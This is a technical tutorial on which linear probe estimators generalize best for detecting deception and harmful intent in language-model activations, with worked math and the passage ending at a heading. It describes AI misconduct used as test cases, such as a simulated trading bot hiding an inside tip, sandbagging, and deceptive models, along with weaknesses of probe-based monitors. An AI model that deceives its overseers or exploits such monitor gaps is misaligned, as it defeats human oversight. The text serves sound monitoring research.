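# Which linear probe estimator generalizes best for detecting lies and harmful intent

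## What a linear probe measures and how its generalization is tested

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a passage and turns them into one score for some property of the passage, such as how deceptive a reply is. Researchers fit the probe on labelled examples, from ten pairs up to a few thousand texts, and then run it on unlabelled text. Running the probe adds little computation because the model computes those numbers anyway.

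Linear probes are mainly intended here for monitoring, to catch a model that lies to its users or helps somebody do something dangerous. Good training examples of deception are scarce, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Researchers therefore train a probe on staged examples and hope that it still works on real ones. Whether it does depends partly on the estimator, the rule that computes the probe from the examples. The four common estimators are difference of class means, linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and principal components, and they generally produce different probes from the same examples.

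### From a passage to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. An activation is the residual stream at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, each activation has 8,192 numbers. The model has 80 layers, so a 50-token reply produces 4,000 activations.

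A probe works at one layer. It has a fixed direction $w$, a list of numbers as long as the activation $x$, and its score is the dot product

$$s(x) = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d.$$

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) use the simplest form of linear probe. They take the activation $x$ at the last token of a text, scale $w$ to length one, and use the dot product of the two as the score. The score is how far $x$ extends along $w$, so changing $x$ at right angles to $w$ does not affect it. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number does not change how texts are ranked, so the estimators' rankings can differ only through the direction of $w$.

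A probe must produce one score for a passage of many tokens, usually by using only the last token or by averaging over the reply. Averaging the activations gives the same score as averaging the token scores, since $w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t w \cdot x_t$. In training, a third option is to treat every token as a separate example, which *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compares with the other two. With this option, long replies count for more, which shifts the class means slightly. The training data also include the variation between tokens, which affects linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression more than a difference of means, because the first two methods take account of how activations vary within a class.

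Researchers must also decide which tokens to include. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, make deception examples from pairs of conversations. One conversation opens with an instruction to be an honest assistant and the other with an instruction to be a deceptive one, and both continue with the same unfinished factual reply. In their illustration, the probe uses activations from only 7 of the 56 tokens, all in the reply. If it also used the instruction tokens, it could succeed by detecting the word "deceptive". Although the reply tokens are identical, their activations differ between the two conversations because the model's attention mechanism moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.

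### What the labels mean

"Lie detection" and "harm detection" cover several targets, and a probe for one need not work for another.

The simplest target is a false statement, such as "Berlin is the capital of France". A model can produce one out of ignorance, whereas a lie must conflict with what the model itself represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it, and calls a false belief inaccuracy. A model's belief is inferred from consistent answers to repeated questions about the same fact, asked without pressure. Suppose a model places Bishkek in Kyrgyzstan when asked neutrally, but agrees with a user who claims to be a geography professor and believes the city is in Germany. Under this definition, the model is lying if it intends the user to accept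 its statement. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) drops the condition about intent and requires only a false statement that the model believes to be false.

Smith and colleagues use "strategic deception" to mean a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. It can work by omission, without any false statement. In one test scenario they discuss, a model playing a trading bot may trade on an inside tip against company policy, and may then deny to its manager that it had the tip. They doubt that this is a clear example of strategic deception, because a model told to play a character may simply be following instructions.

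Harm divides in a similar way. "Tell me how to make a bomb" is a harmful request because of what the user wants, while "Sorry, I cannot provide information on that" is a refusal, which is something the model does. The two usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but a model can comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) finds distinct internal directions for them. Harmful intent in the model itself is separate from both. An example would be a model that behaves helpfully during testing and turns against its operators once they deploy it, without any user having asked for anything bad.

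One case from Smith and colleagues shows how far these can come apart. A user says that a correct answer to a virology question will help build a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. The model gives a wrong letter. The request is harmful and the answer looks like a lie, yet the model's aim, if it has one, is to prevent harm. (The model they tried, Gemma 3 27B, often went on to announce that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plan, which makes it a poor liar.)

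### Ranking and thresholds

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one. Chance is 0.5. Suppose a probe gives five honest replies the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five deceptive replies the scores 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The deceptive reply scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible honest-deceptive pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92.

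Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, also needs a threshold. If the probe flags every reply scoring above 4.5, it gets nine of ten right. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of deceptive replies the probe catches when the threshold is set to the false-alarm rate an operator will tolerate. With one false alarm allowed among the five honest replies (20%), recall is 100%. With none allowed, the threshold has to rise above 7, and recall drops to 60%. Real monitors need far stricter limits than 20%. Cooney and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary chat replies, which still means 1,000 false alarms in every 100,000 honest replies.

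Now suppose the same probe meets replies in a new format, and the format adds 6 to every score.

| | Honest scores | Deceptive scores | AUROC | Accuracy at 4.5 | Recall at 20% false positives, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.92 | 90% | 100% |
| New format | 7, 8, 9, 10, 13 | 11, 12, 14, 15, 16 | 0.92 | 50% | 100% |

If the new format adds the same vector $v$ to every activation, each score becomes $w \cdot (x + v) = w \cdot x + w \cdot v$. Every score shifts by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. However, all the replies now score above the old threshold, so it no longer separates them.

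Real probes also show that a threshold can transfer poorly even when AUROC holds up better. Sadhu and colleagues tested a difference-of-means probe for breaches of written rules across 20 regulatory domains. AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median false positive rate of 7% in others, but 26–31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues on models fine-tuned to lie, a probe modelled on one from the evaluation group Apollo Research had a median AUROC of 0.75. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, was 0.52, barely above chance. When the same researchers replicated Apollo's original result, they found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies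 a reply by its average score. Correcting this cut recall on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%, without changing the probe's direction.

Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing estimators. According to Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression scores centre on zero and raw difference-of-means scores do not, so no single threshold suits both. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC because accuracy penalizes a detector for a badly placed threshold even when its ranking is good. But AUROC gives equal weight to the whole ranking, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm limit depends only on the top of it. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) sets each method's threshold on harmless text from the new domain, which requires no examples of the bad behaviour, and then compares recall. Any scoring rule will land near the target false-alarm rate under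 this procedure, so meeting the target doesn't show that one method is better than another.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe ranks negative examples above positive ones more often than not. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on statements that came after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and they labeled the true statements as lies because those defied the instruction. On ordinary true and false statements, that probe scored about 0.28, so it had found a real signal but with the sign reversed.

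### The transfer test

The basic test of generalization is to fit a probe on dataset A and score it on dataset B. Scoring it on a held-out fifth of dataset A does not test this, because any quirk of the dataset that separates the classes in the training part will also separate them in the held-out part.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a logistic regression probe on role-played deception in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used layer 15 throughout, averaged over the reply, and kept the penalty fixed. They then tested the probe on two versions of the insider-trading scenario, where AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706, and on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), where it was 0.606. A score that low could mean that the activations lack the information or that the probe learned the wrong direction. To tell which, Yoo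 and Skapars also fitted probes directly on each test set, using only the 100 directions of greatest variance in the role-play data. Those probes reached AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950, which shows that the activations contained the information but the direction learned from role-play missed much of it.

New test data can differ from the training data by a little or a lot. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception test sets has the same design as their training data, with identical replies under different instructions, and four of their five probes score above 0.95 on it. On another, where the replies themselves differ, the best probe scores 0.706. An average of the two would mostly reflect how many easy test sets the researchers had picked. The drop in score between A and B is also not enough to judge an estimator, since a probe that scores 0.6 on both shows no drop but is still nearly useless.

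### Four choices that can pass for an estimator effect

Of these factors, the training data probably matters most. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in its deception probes' performance to the choice of prompt, meaning the pair of instructions that produces the honest and deceptive examples. Cooney and colleagues replaced the Apollo probe's training set with the more varied ones from that paper, and balanced accuracy changed by enough to look decisive in a comparison of two estimators. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

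The choice of layer matters because performance varies with depth and because searching for the best layer inflates the result. Sadhu and colleagues tested random directions with their own procedure, which picks the best of 17 layers on labelled validation examples. The random directions averaged an AUROC of 0.71, instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. An estimator that searches more layers therefore has an advantage. Using the same layer for every estimator removes that advantage, but the choice of layer can still favour one of them. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layer with a difference-of-means probe and acknowledge a mild bias towards it. Ying and colleagues shortlisted five layers using logistic regression, then compared it with difference of means and linear discriminant analysis at those layers.

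Whether a probe should average over tokens depends on where in the text the evidence is. In Bajwa and Poesio's data on flattering agreement, the replies share a template and differ mainly in the final answer, so the last token works best and averaging dilutes the signal. In their data on high-stakes situations, the evidence is spread over the whole conversation, and averaging works better. This choice complicates comparisons between published probes. Apollo's probe is a logistic regression trained on every token of simple factual claims, while Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's truthfulness probe is a difference of means taken at the last token of a different set of statements. If one transfers better, the cause could be the estimator, the choice of tokens or the training statements.

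Regularization strength is the size of the penalty that keeps the weights of a logistic regression small, and it changes the direction as well as the length of $w$. Ying and colleagues tried six values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$ and chose $10^{-4}$; Yoo and Skapars used 10. "Logistic regression" therefore covers a family of probes, and a finding can depend on which one is used. Ying and colleagues report that chat training moves flattering lies away from other kinds of falsehood inside the model, but in the Qwen models this appears only with a penalty of 1, not $10^{-4}$. Reports of the same penalty also differ, with Bajwa and Poesio giving Apollo's as 10 and Ying and colleagues giving it as 1.

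To find which rule for computing the direction $w$ loses the least performance on new data, a study should use the same model, training examples, layer, tokens and token averaging for every rule, and score each $w$ on the same unseen datasets. Regularization should also be comparable, but a difference of means has no penalty to set, so the estimators can't all use the same value. Instead, each estimator's settings, if it has any, should be tuned with equal effort, using only the training data. Few studies do all of this, so most of the evidence should be discounted somewhat.

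## How the four estimators compute a direction

All four estimators use activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from one layer, each a list of $d$ numbers. Three of them also need a label $y_i$ for every activation, which is 1 if the example has the property of interest and 0 if it doesn't. The fourth, principal components, needs labels only at the end, to choose the direction's sign.

The four estimators rely mainly on two summaries of the labelled data: the difference between the class means, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, and the within-class covariance $\Sigma$, which is the covariance of the activations after subtracting each one's class mean. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each coordinate among examples with the same label, and the off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.

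### An example with two coordinates

Two numbers per activation are enough to make the estimators disagree. Let the property be truth, and let the activation of a statement be

$$x = z\,(1, 0) + f\,(1, 1) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $z$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, with half the statements true. The nuisance feature $f$, such as the formality of the wording, is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 in both classes, so it carries no information about truth. The last term is Gaussian noise with variance 0.25 in each coordinate.

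The class means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so $\delta = (2, 0)$. Within a class, each coordinate has variance $2 + 0.25 = 2.25$, and the two coordinates have covariance 2 because both contain $f$:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For any direction $w$, the mean scores of the two classes differ by $w \cdot \delta$, and the scores within a class have standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$. The ratio of the two is the sensitivity index $d'$. If one draws a true and a false statement at random, the difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean $w \cdot \delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top \Sigma w$. The probability that this difference is positive is the AUROC, so

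$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad d' = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. These are the results for three of the estimators, with the arithmetic to follow:

| Estimator | Direction $w$ | Gap between mean scores | Within-class standard deviation | $d'$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
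| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| LDA | (9, −8) | 18 | 6.18 | 2.91 | 0.98 |
| Top component of pooled data | (0.79, 0.62) | 1.58 | 2.05 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All of these figures are in-distribution, and the ranking can change once the relation between $f$ and the label does.

### Difference of means

The simplest estimator sets $w = \delta$. Among unit vectors, the one in this direction puts the mean scores of the two classes furthest apart, since $w \cdot \delta$ is largest when $w$ points the same way as $\delta$. The estimator ignores how widely the scores scatter around those means. Every example in a class has the same influence on the result, however easy or hard it is to classify.

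In the example, $w$ is proportional to $(1, 0)$, the direction along which truth moves the activation. But the nuisance feature $f$ also moves the first coordinate, so the score mixes the two. The nuisance feature contributes 2 of the within-class variance of 2.25. The gap between the means is 2 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2.25} = 1.5$, so $d' = 1.33$ and the AUROC is $\Phi(0.94) = 0.83$.

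### Linear discriminant analysis

LDA maximizes the gap between the class means relative to the scatter within the classes, which means maximizing

$$d'^2 = \frac{(w \cdot \delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

To solve this, substitute $u = \Sigma^{1/2} w$. The denominator becomes $\|u\|^2$ and the numerator $(u \cdot \Sigma^{-1/2}\delta)^2$. The best $u$ therefore points along $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, and undoing the substitution gives

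$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

For the example, the determinant of $\Sigma$ is $2.25^2 - 2^2 = 1.0625$, and

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{1.0625}\begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & -2 \\ -2 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{(4.5,\,-4)}{1.0625},$$

which points along $(9, -8)$. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes and is useless by itself. LDA gives it a large negative weight because it measures $f$, and subtracting it from the first coordinate cancels most of the formality. A change of one unit in $f$ moves the score $9x_1 - 8x_2$ by only 1, while the change from false to true moves it by 18. The within-class variance of the score is $2.25 \times (81 + 64) - 2 \times 2 \times 72 = 38.25$, so $d' = 18/6.18 = 2.91$ and the AUROC is $\Phi(2.06) = 0.98$.

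*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that, geometrically, the substitution makes LDA a difference of means in whitened data. Whitening multiplies every activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, so that within each class the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

There is also a derivation from probabilities. If each class is Gaussian and both have covariance $\Sigma$, the log of the ratio between the two class densities at $x$ is

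$$\log\frac{p(x \mid 1)}{p(x \mid 0)} = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x + \text{constant}.$$

The quadratic terms cancel because the covariances are equal. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, introduce LDA as the maximum likelihood classifier for such data. They then derive difference of means as the special case where $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity, which crudely assumes that activations scatter equally in all directions.

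Marks and Tegmark motivate the cruder version, $w = \delta$, with a sketch much like the example here, in which truth has one direction and an independent feature has another that isn't at right angles to it. They want the direction that represents truth, which $\delta$ recovers and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ tilts away from. They call $w = \delta$ the mass-mean probe, but they use the same name for $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which they recommend for data from the same distribution as the training set. In their experiments, they use $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ when they test a probe on held-out data from the dataset it was trained on, and $\delta$ everywhere else. Comparing their in-distribution and transfer accuracies therefore compares two estimators as well as two kinds of data.

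### The path between LDA and difference of means

LDA needs the inverse of $\Sigma$. For activations with 8,192 coordinates, $\Sigma$ has about 33.6 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than coordinates the estimated matrix has no inverse at all. A standard remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, called a ridge:

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is LDA. As $\lambda$ grows, $\lambda I$ swamps $\Sigma$, the inverse approaches $I/\lambda$, and $w_\lambda$ turns towards $\delta$. To see what happens in between, write $v_1, \dots, v_d$ for the principal components of $\Sigma$ and $s_1, \dots, s_d$ for the variances along them. Then

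$$w_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{v_j \cdot \delta}{s_j + \lambda}\, v_j.$$

LDA multiplies each component of $\delta$ by $1/(s_j + \lambda)$. This amplifies the components along which activations vary little within a class, and the ridge $\lambda$ limits the amplification.

In the example, the components are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, with variance 4.25, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, with variance 0.25. LDA weights the second component 17 times as heavily as the first. This ratio falls to $8.25/4.25$, or 1.9, with $\lambda = 4$ and to 1.04 with $\lambda = 100$.

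| Ridge $\lambda$ | Direction of $w_\lambda$ | In-distribution AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | (1, −0.89) | 0.98 |
| 1 | (1, −0.62) | 0.96 |
| 4 | (1, −0.32) | 0.90 |
| 10 | (1, −0.16) | 0.86 |
| 100 | (1, −0.02) | 0.83 |
| No limit (difference of means) | (1, 0) | 0.83 |

Many implementations use shrinkage instead, replacing $\Sigma$ by $(1-\alpha)\Sigma + \alpha v I$, where $v$ is the average variance and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. This gives the same direction as a ridge with $\lambda = \alpha v/(1-\alpha)$. A paper that reports "LDA" results without the ridge or shrinkage value leaves the estimator partly unspecified, because a heavily shrunk LDA is nearly a difference of means.

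Standardizing the activations also moves a difference of means part of the way towards LDA. Suppose that a researcher divides each coordinate by its within-class standard deviation before taking the class means. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the within-class variances. The standardized activation is $D^{-1/2}x$, the difference of means becomes $D^{-1/2}\delta$, and the score is

$$(D^{-1/2}\delta) \cdot (D^{-1/2}x) = (D^{-1}\delta) \cdot x.$$

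In terms of the original activations, the direction is $D^{-1}\delta$, which is LDA with every off-diagonal entry of $\Sigma$ set to zero (diagonal LDA). Standard software divides by the standard deviation of the whole dataset, which includes the gap between the classes, so its result only approximates diagonal LDA. The approximation is good when no single coordinate separates the classes well. In the example, both coordinates have within-class variance 2.25, so standardizing leaves the direction at $(1, 0)$ and the AUROC at 0.83. LDA does better there only because it uses the covariance between the coordinates, which standardizing ignores.

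LDA without a ridge gives the same scores, up to a constant, whether or not the features are standardized, because the inverse covariance undoes any rescaling. Standardizing does change the results of ridge LDA, penalized logistic regression and principal components, so it can change how the estimators compare.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression models the probability of label 1 as $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x_i + b)})$ and chooses $w$ and the intercept $b$ to minimize

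$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\log\!\left(1 + e^{w \cdot x_i + b}\right) - y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The first part is the log loss and the second is the L2 penalty. There is no closed formula for the solution, but setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero shows what it is made of:

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - p_i)\,x_i.$$

The direction is a weighted sum of the training activations, where each activation's weight is the classifier's remaining error on it. The penalty controls how evenly the weights are spread.

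When the penalty $\lambda$ is very large, $w$ is close to zero and the classifier assigns nearly the same probability $p_i$ to every example. With balanced classes, $p_i$ is close to ½, so positive examples get a weight of about +½ and negative ones about −½. The sum is then $w \approx \delta/(4\lambda)$, which is proportional to the difference of means. With unbalanced classes, $w$ has the same direction if the penalty excludes the intercept $b$, because $b$ then absorbs the imbalance. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) contains a related result for ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares instead of log loss. In one setting, the bound on ridge regression's classification error approaches the bound for a simple averaging estimator as the penalty grows.

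**Gaussian classes and unlimited data.** Take two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, centred so that the midpoint between their means is zero. Replace the sum above by an average over the whole distribution. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, splits that average into two parts, and the condition for the minimum becomes

$$\lambda w = a\,\delta - h\,\Sigma w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = a\,(h\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

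where $a$ is a positive number and $h$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, which is at most ¼. This is ridge LDA with a ridge of $\lambda/h$. So under these conditions penalized logistic regression never leaves the path in the table above, and the penalty only decides where on the path it stops.

With no penalty, the solution is the LDA direction, as Marks and Tegmark prove in their Theorem F.1. They whiten the data so that the two classes become round clouds. The best direction then runs from one mean to the other, and transforming it back gives $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The printed theorem restricts $w$ to length one, but the result needs the length to be free, because fixing it acts like a penalty and generally moves the solution to another point on the ridge path.

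**Separable data and a vanishing penalty.** Training sets are usually small compared with the number of coordinates. If there are no more examples than coordinates, some direction will almost always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The unpenalized loss then has no minimum, because making a separating $w$ longer always lowers it. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the length of $w$ grow without limit, which leaves its direction to be determined.

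Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent ends up at the maximum-margin separator, the direction that leaves the widest empty band between the classes. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) would find the same direction. This happens because each example is weighted in the sum by its remaining error, which is about $e^{-m}$ for a correctly classified example far from the boundary, where $m$ is its distance from the boundary in units of the score. If $w$ has grown until the closest examples have $m = 10$ and others have $m = 20$, the closest ones count about 22,000 times as much. In the end only those few examples determine the direction, whereas in a difference of means all examples count equally. Soudry and colleagues credit Rosset and co-authors (2004) with the matching result for an explicit penalty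 that shrinks to zero.

The direction converges extremely slowly. After $t$ steps the loss has fallen in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction typically falls only as $1/\log t$. Software that stops when the loss is small enough may therefore return a direction that is still some distance from the limit. With balanced classes, the first step of gradient descent from $w = 0$ goes along $\delta$, so stopping early has some of the effect of a penalty. The result is specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimizers such as Adam can converge to a different direction.

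Logistic regression approaches the hard-margin SVM on separable data with almost no penalty, and it approaches the mass-mean probe with a heavy penalty. The categories in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) can obscure these relationships, because they group a linear SVM with the mass-mean probe as "geometry-oriented" and put logistic regression in a separate, "statistics-based" category.

The penalty is hard to compare between papers. Mallen and Belrose fix it at $10^{-3}$. The library scikit-learn takes an inverse penalty $C$ and sums the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so its $C$ corresponds to $1/(n\lambda)$ in the formula above. With 1,000 examples, its default of $C = 1$ means $\lambda = 10^{-3}$. The scale of the activations also matters. Multiplying them all by 10 has the same effect on the direction as dividing $\lambda$ by 100, so a penalty that is heavy for one model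 or layer may be negligible for another.

### Principal components of the activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Researchers use it to build probes in three ways, which can give very different results.

The most direct use is to pool the activations of both classes without labels and take the top component as $w$. The covariance of the pooled data is

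$$T = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples. The first term is the scatter within the classes and the second comes from the gap between them. The top component is the unit vector that maximizes $w^\top T w$. If activations scatter equally in all directions within a class, the gap breaks the tie and the top component is $\delta$. Otherwise the label has to compete with everything else that varies.

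In the example, with $\pi = ½$, the gap adds $\delta\delta^\top/4$, which is 1 in the top left corner:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue is 4.81, with eigenvector $(0.79, 0.62)$. This eigenvector points close to the nuisance feature's direction, $(1, 1)$, because formality varies more than truth does. The mean scores differ by $2 \times 0.788 = 1.58$. The within-class variance is $2.25 + 4 \times 0.788 \times 0.615 = 4.19$, so $d' = 1.58/2.05 = 0.77$ and the AUROC is $\Phi(0.54) = 0.71$.

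The top principal components depend on what else varies in the dataset besides truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark deliberately built datasets of statements that share a template and a topic, and for the larger Llama 2 models true and false statements separate clearly along the top two components. When they took activations from the last word of the statement instead of the full stop after it, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that all those ending in "China" sat together whether or not they were true. For statements such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", they used only numbers between 51 and 99, because when they included smaller numbers the top components mostly reflected the size of the numbers.

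### Principal components of contrast-pair differences

A second use of PCA removes much of this competition by pairing the data. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, take a question and append each of two opposite answers. One pair consists of "Is the sentiment of 'I loved this movie.' positive or negative?" followed by "positive", and the same question followed by "negative". One text in each pair is true and the other false, but the method isn't told which. It has four steps:

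1. Collect the activations $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ at the last token of the two texts.
2. Subtract from all the $x_i^+$ their mean, and from all the $x_i^-$ theirs. This removes the constant effect of ending in one answer word or the other.
3. Take the difference $c_i = x_i^+ - x_i^-$ for each pair, using the centred activations.
4. Use the top principal component of the $c_i$ as $w$.

Burns and colleagues call this contrastive representation clustering, or CRC. Step 3 cancels anything that both texts in a pair share, such as the topic or the length of the question.

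To apply it to the example, let $f$ be the same for both texts in a pair, while $z$ takes opposite values and the noise is independent. Then $c_i = 2z_i\,(1, 0)$ plus noise of variance 0.5 in each coordinate. With equally many pairs of each kind, the covariance of the differences is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its top component is $(1, 0)$, the same as the difference of means. On single statements the AUROC is therefore also 0.83, up from 0.71. If the probe may score both texts of a test pair and subtract, $f$ cancels there too and the AUROC is above 0.999. A monitor that reads a model's free-form reply has no second text to subtract, so results that depend on paired scoring say little about monitoring.

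At first sight nothing in this procedure has to do with truth. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives a reason in a post about VINC-S, a probing method that extends CRC. It starts from the identity

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B).$$

Let $A$ be the score $w \cdot x^+$ and $B$ the score $w \cdot x^-$. The top component maximizes the left-hand side, the variance of the difference between the two scores, so it favours directions along which scores vary widely and the two members of a pair have opposite scores. A consistent judge who rates a statement as very likely should rate its negation as very unlikely. A direction that behaves like this has a negative covariance, which makes the last term positive.

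In the example, each score has variance $1 + 2 + 0.25 = 3.25$ along the first coordinate. The covariance between the two scores is $-1$ from truth and $+2$ from the shared formality, so the variance of their difference is $3.25 + 3.25 - 2 = 4.5$. Along the second coordinate, each score has variance 2.25 and the covariance is 2, so the variance of the difference is only 0.5. CRC therefore chooses the first coordinate, even though its covariance is positive. CRC rewards negation consistency but doesn't require it, so it could choose an inconsistent direction with enough variance. Properties other than truth can also flip between the two texts of a pair, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) discusses how the most prominent of them can mislead the probe.

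The method also depends on the balance of the labels, even though it doesn't use them. If a share $\pi$ of the pairs has the true text first, centring leaves a truth-related variance proportional to $4\pi(1-\pi)$. This factor is 1 when the pairs are evenly split, 0.36 when $\pi = 0.9$, and zero when the true text is always in the same position. The post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that imbalance can impair such methods, including contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS is the main method of Burns and colleagues and optimizes a consistency loss directly.

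The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The data has the same variance along $w$ and $-w$, but one direction ranks true statements above false ones and the other does the reverse. Mallen and Belrose choose the sign with labelled validation data, flipping $w$ if its AUROC is below 0.5. Burns and colleagues report the better of the two possible accuracies, which uses labels in the same way, although they also outline a way to identify the true side from the logic of conjunctions. The choice requires only one bit of information, but a wrong choice turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

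Burns and colleagues raise a different objection to their own method, which is that variance isn't a meaningful property of a network. One could stretch a direction and have the next layer shrink it without changing the model's behaviour. Their alternative, which they compare to LDA without labels, splits the scores at zero and minimizes the variance on each side relative to the total variance. The choice made little difference to accuracy. Averaged over their datasets and five models, the alternative reached 70.2%, the top component 70.1% and CCS 71.2%, while logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%.

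EleutherAI's VINC-S combines several of these ideas in one matrix and uses its top eigenvector as the direction. One term of the matrix is proportional to $\delta\delta^\top$, and keeping only that term gives the difference of means. Keeping only the variance and consistency terms, with equal weights, gives CRC.

### Linear artificial tomography

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, use linear artificial tomography (LAT), a close relative of CRC. For a behaviour such as honesty, they run the model on the same text under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one. They subtract the paired activations, scale each difference to a standard size, and take the top component. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough. Labels then determine the direction's sign.

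If every difference runs from honest to dishonest, each equals $\delta$ plus some noise, and their average is $\delta$. PCA begins by subtracting the average, so it would remove $\delta$. Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every second difference. The average is then close to zero, and the covariance contains $\delta\delta^\top$ as well as the covariance of the noise. In the example, pairs with a shared $f$ give the covariance above, with 4.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal, if the signs alternate. Otherwise, both entries are 0.5 and the top component is arbitrary. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) describes LAT as centring the differences before PCA. This is harmless if the correct and incorrect versions come in mixed order, but it would remove $\delta$ if the incorrect version were always subtracted from the correct one.

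When the order within each pair is known, it is easier to average the differences without reversing any signs, which gives the difference of means. In this setting, LAT estimates $\delta$ indirectly, and its estimate can shift towards whatever else varies most between the two versions.

For concepts such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues often pair texts at random, without labels. The difference between two independent activations has covariance $2T$, twice that of the pooled activations, so both have the same principal components. Apart from the rescaling of each difference, random pairing is therefore equivalent to the first use of PCA, and nuisance features can again affect the direction. It may still work well if the prompt makes the activations vary mainly with the concept. Their template ends with words such as "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", which should have this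 effect at the last token.

### Truncation before fitting a classifier

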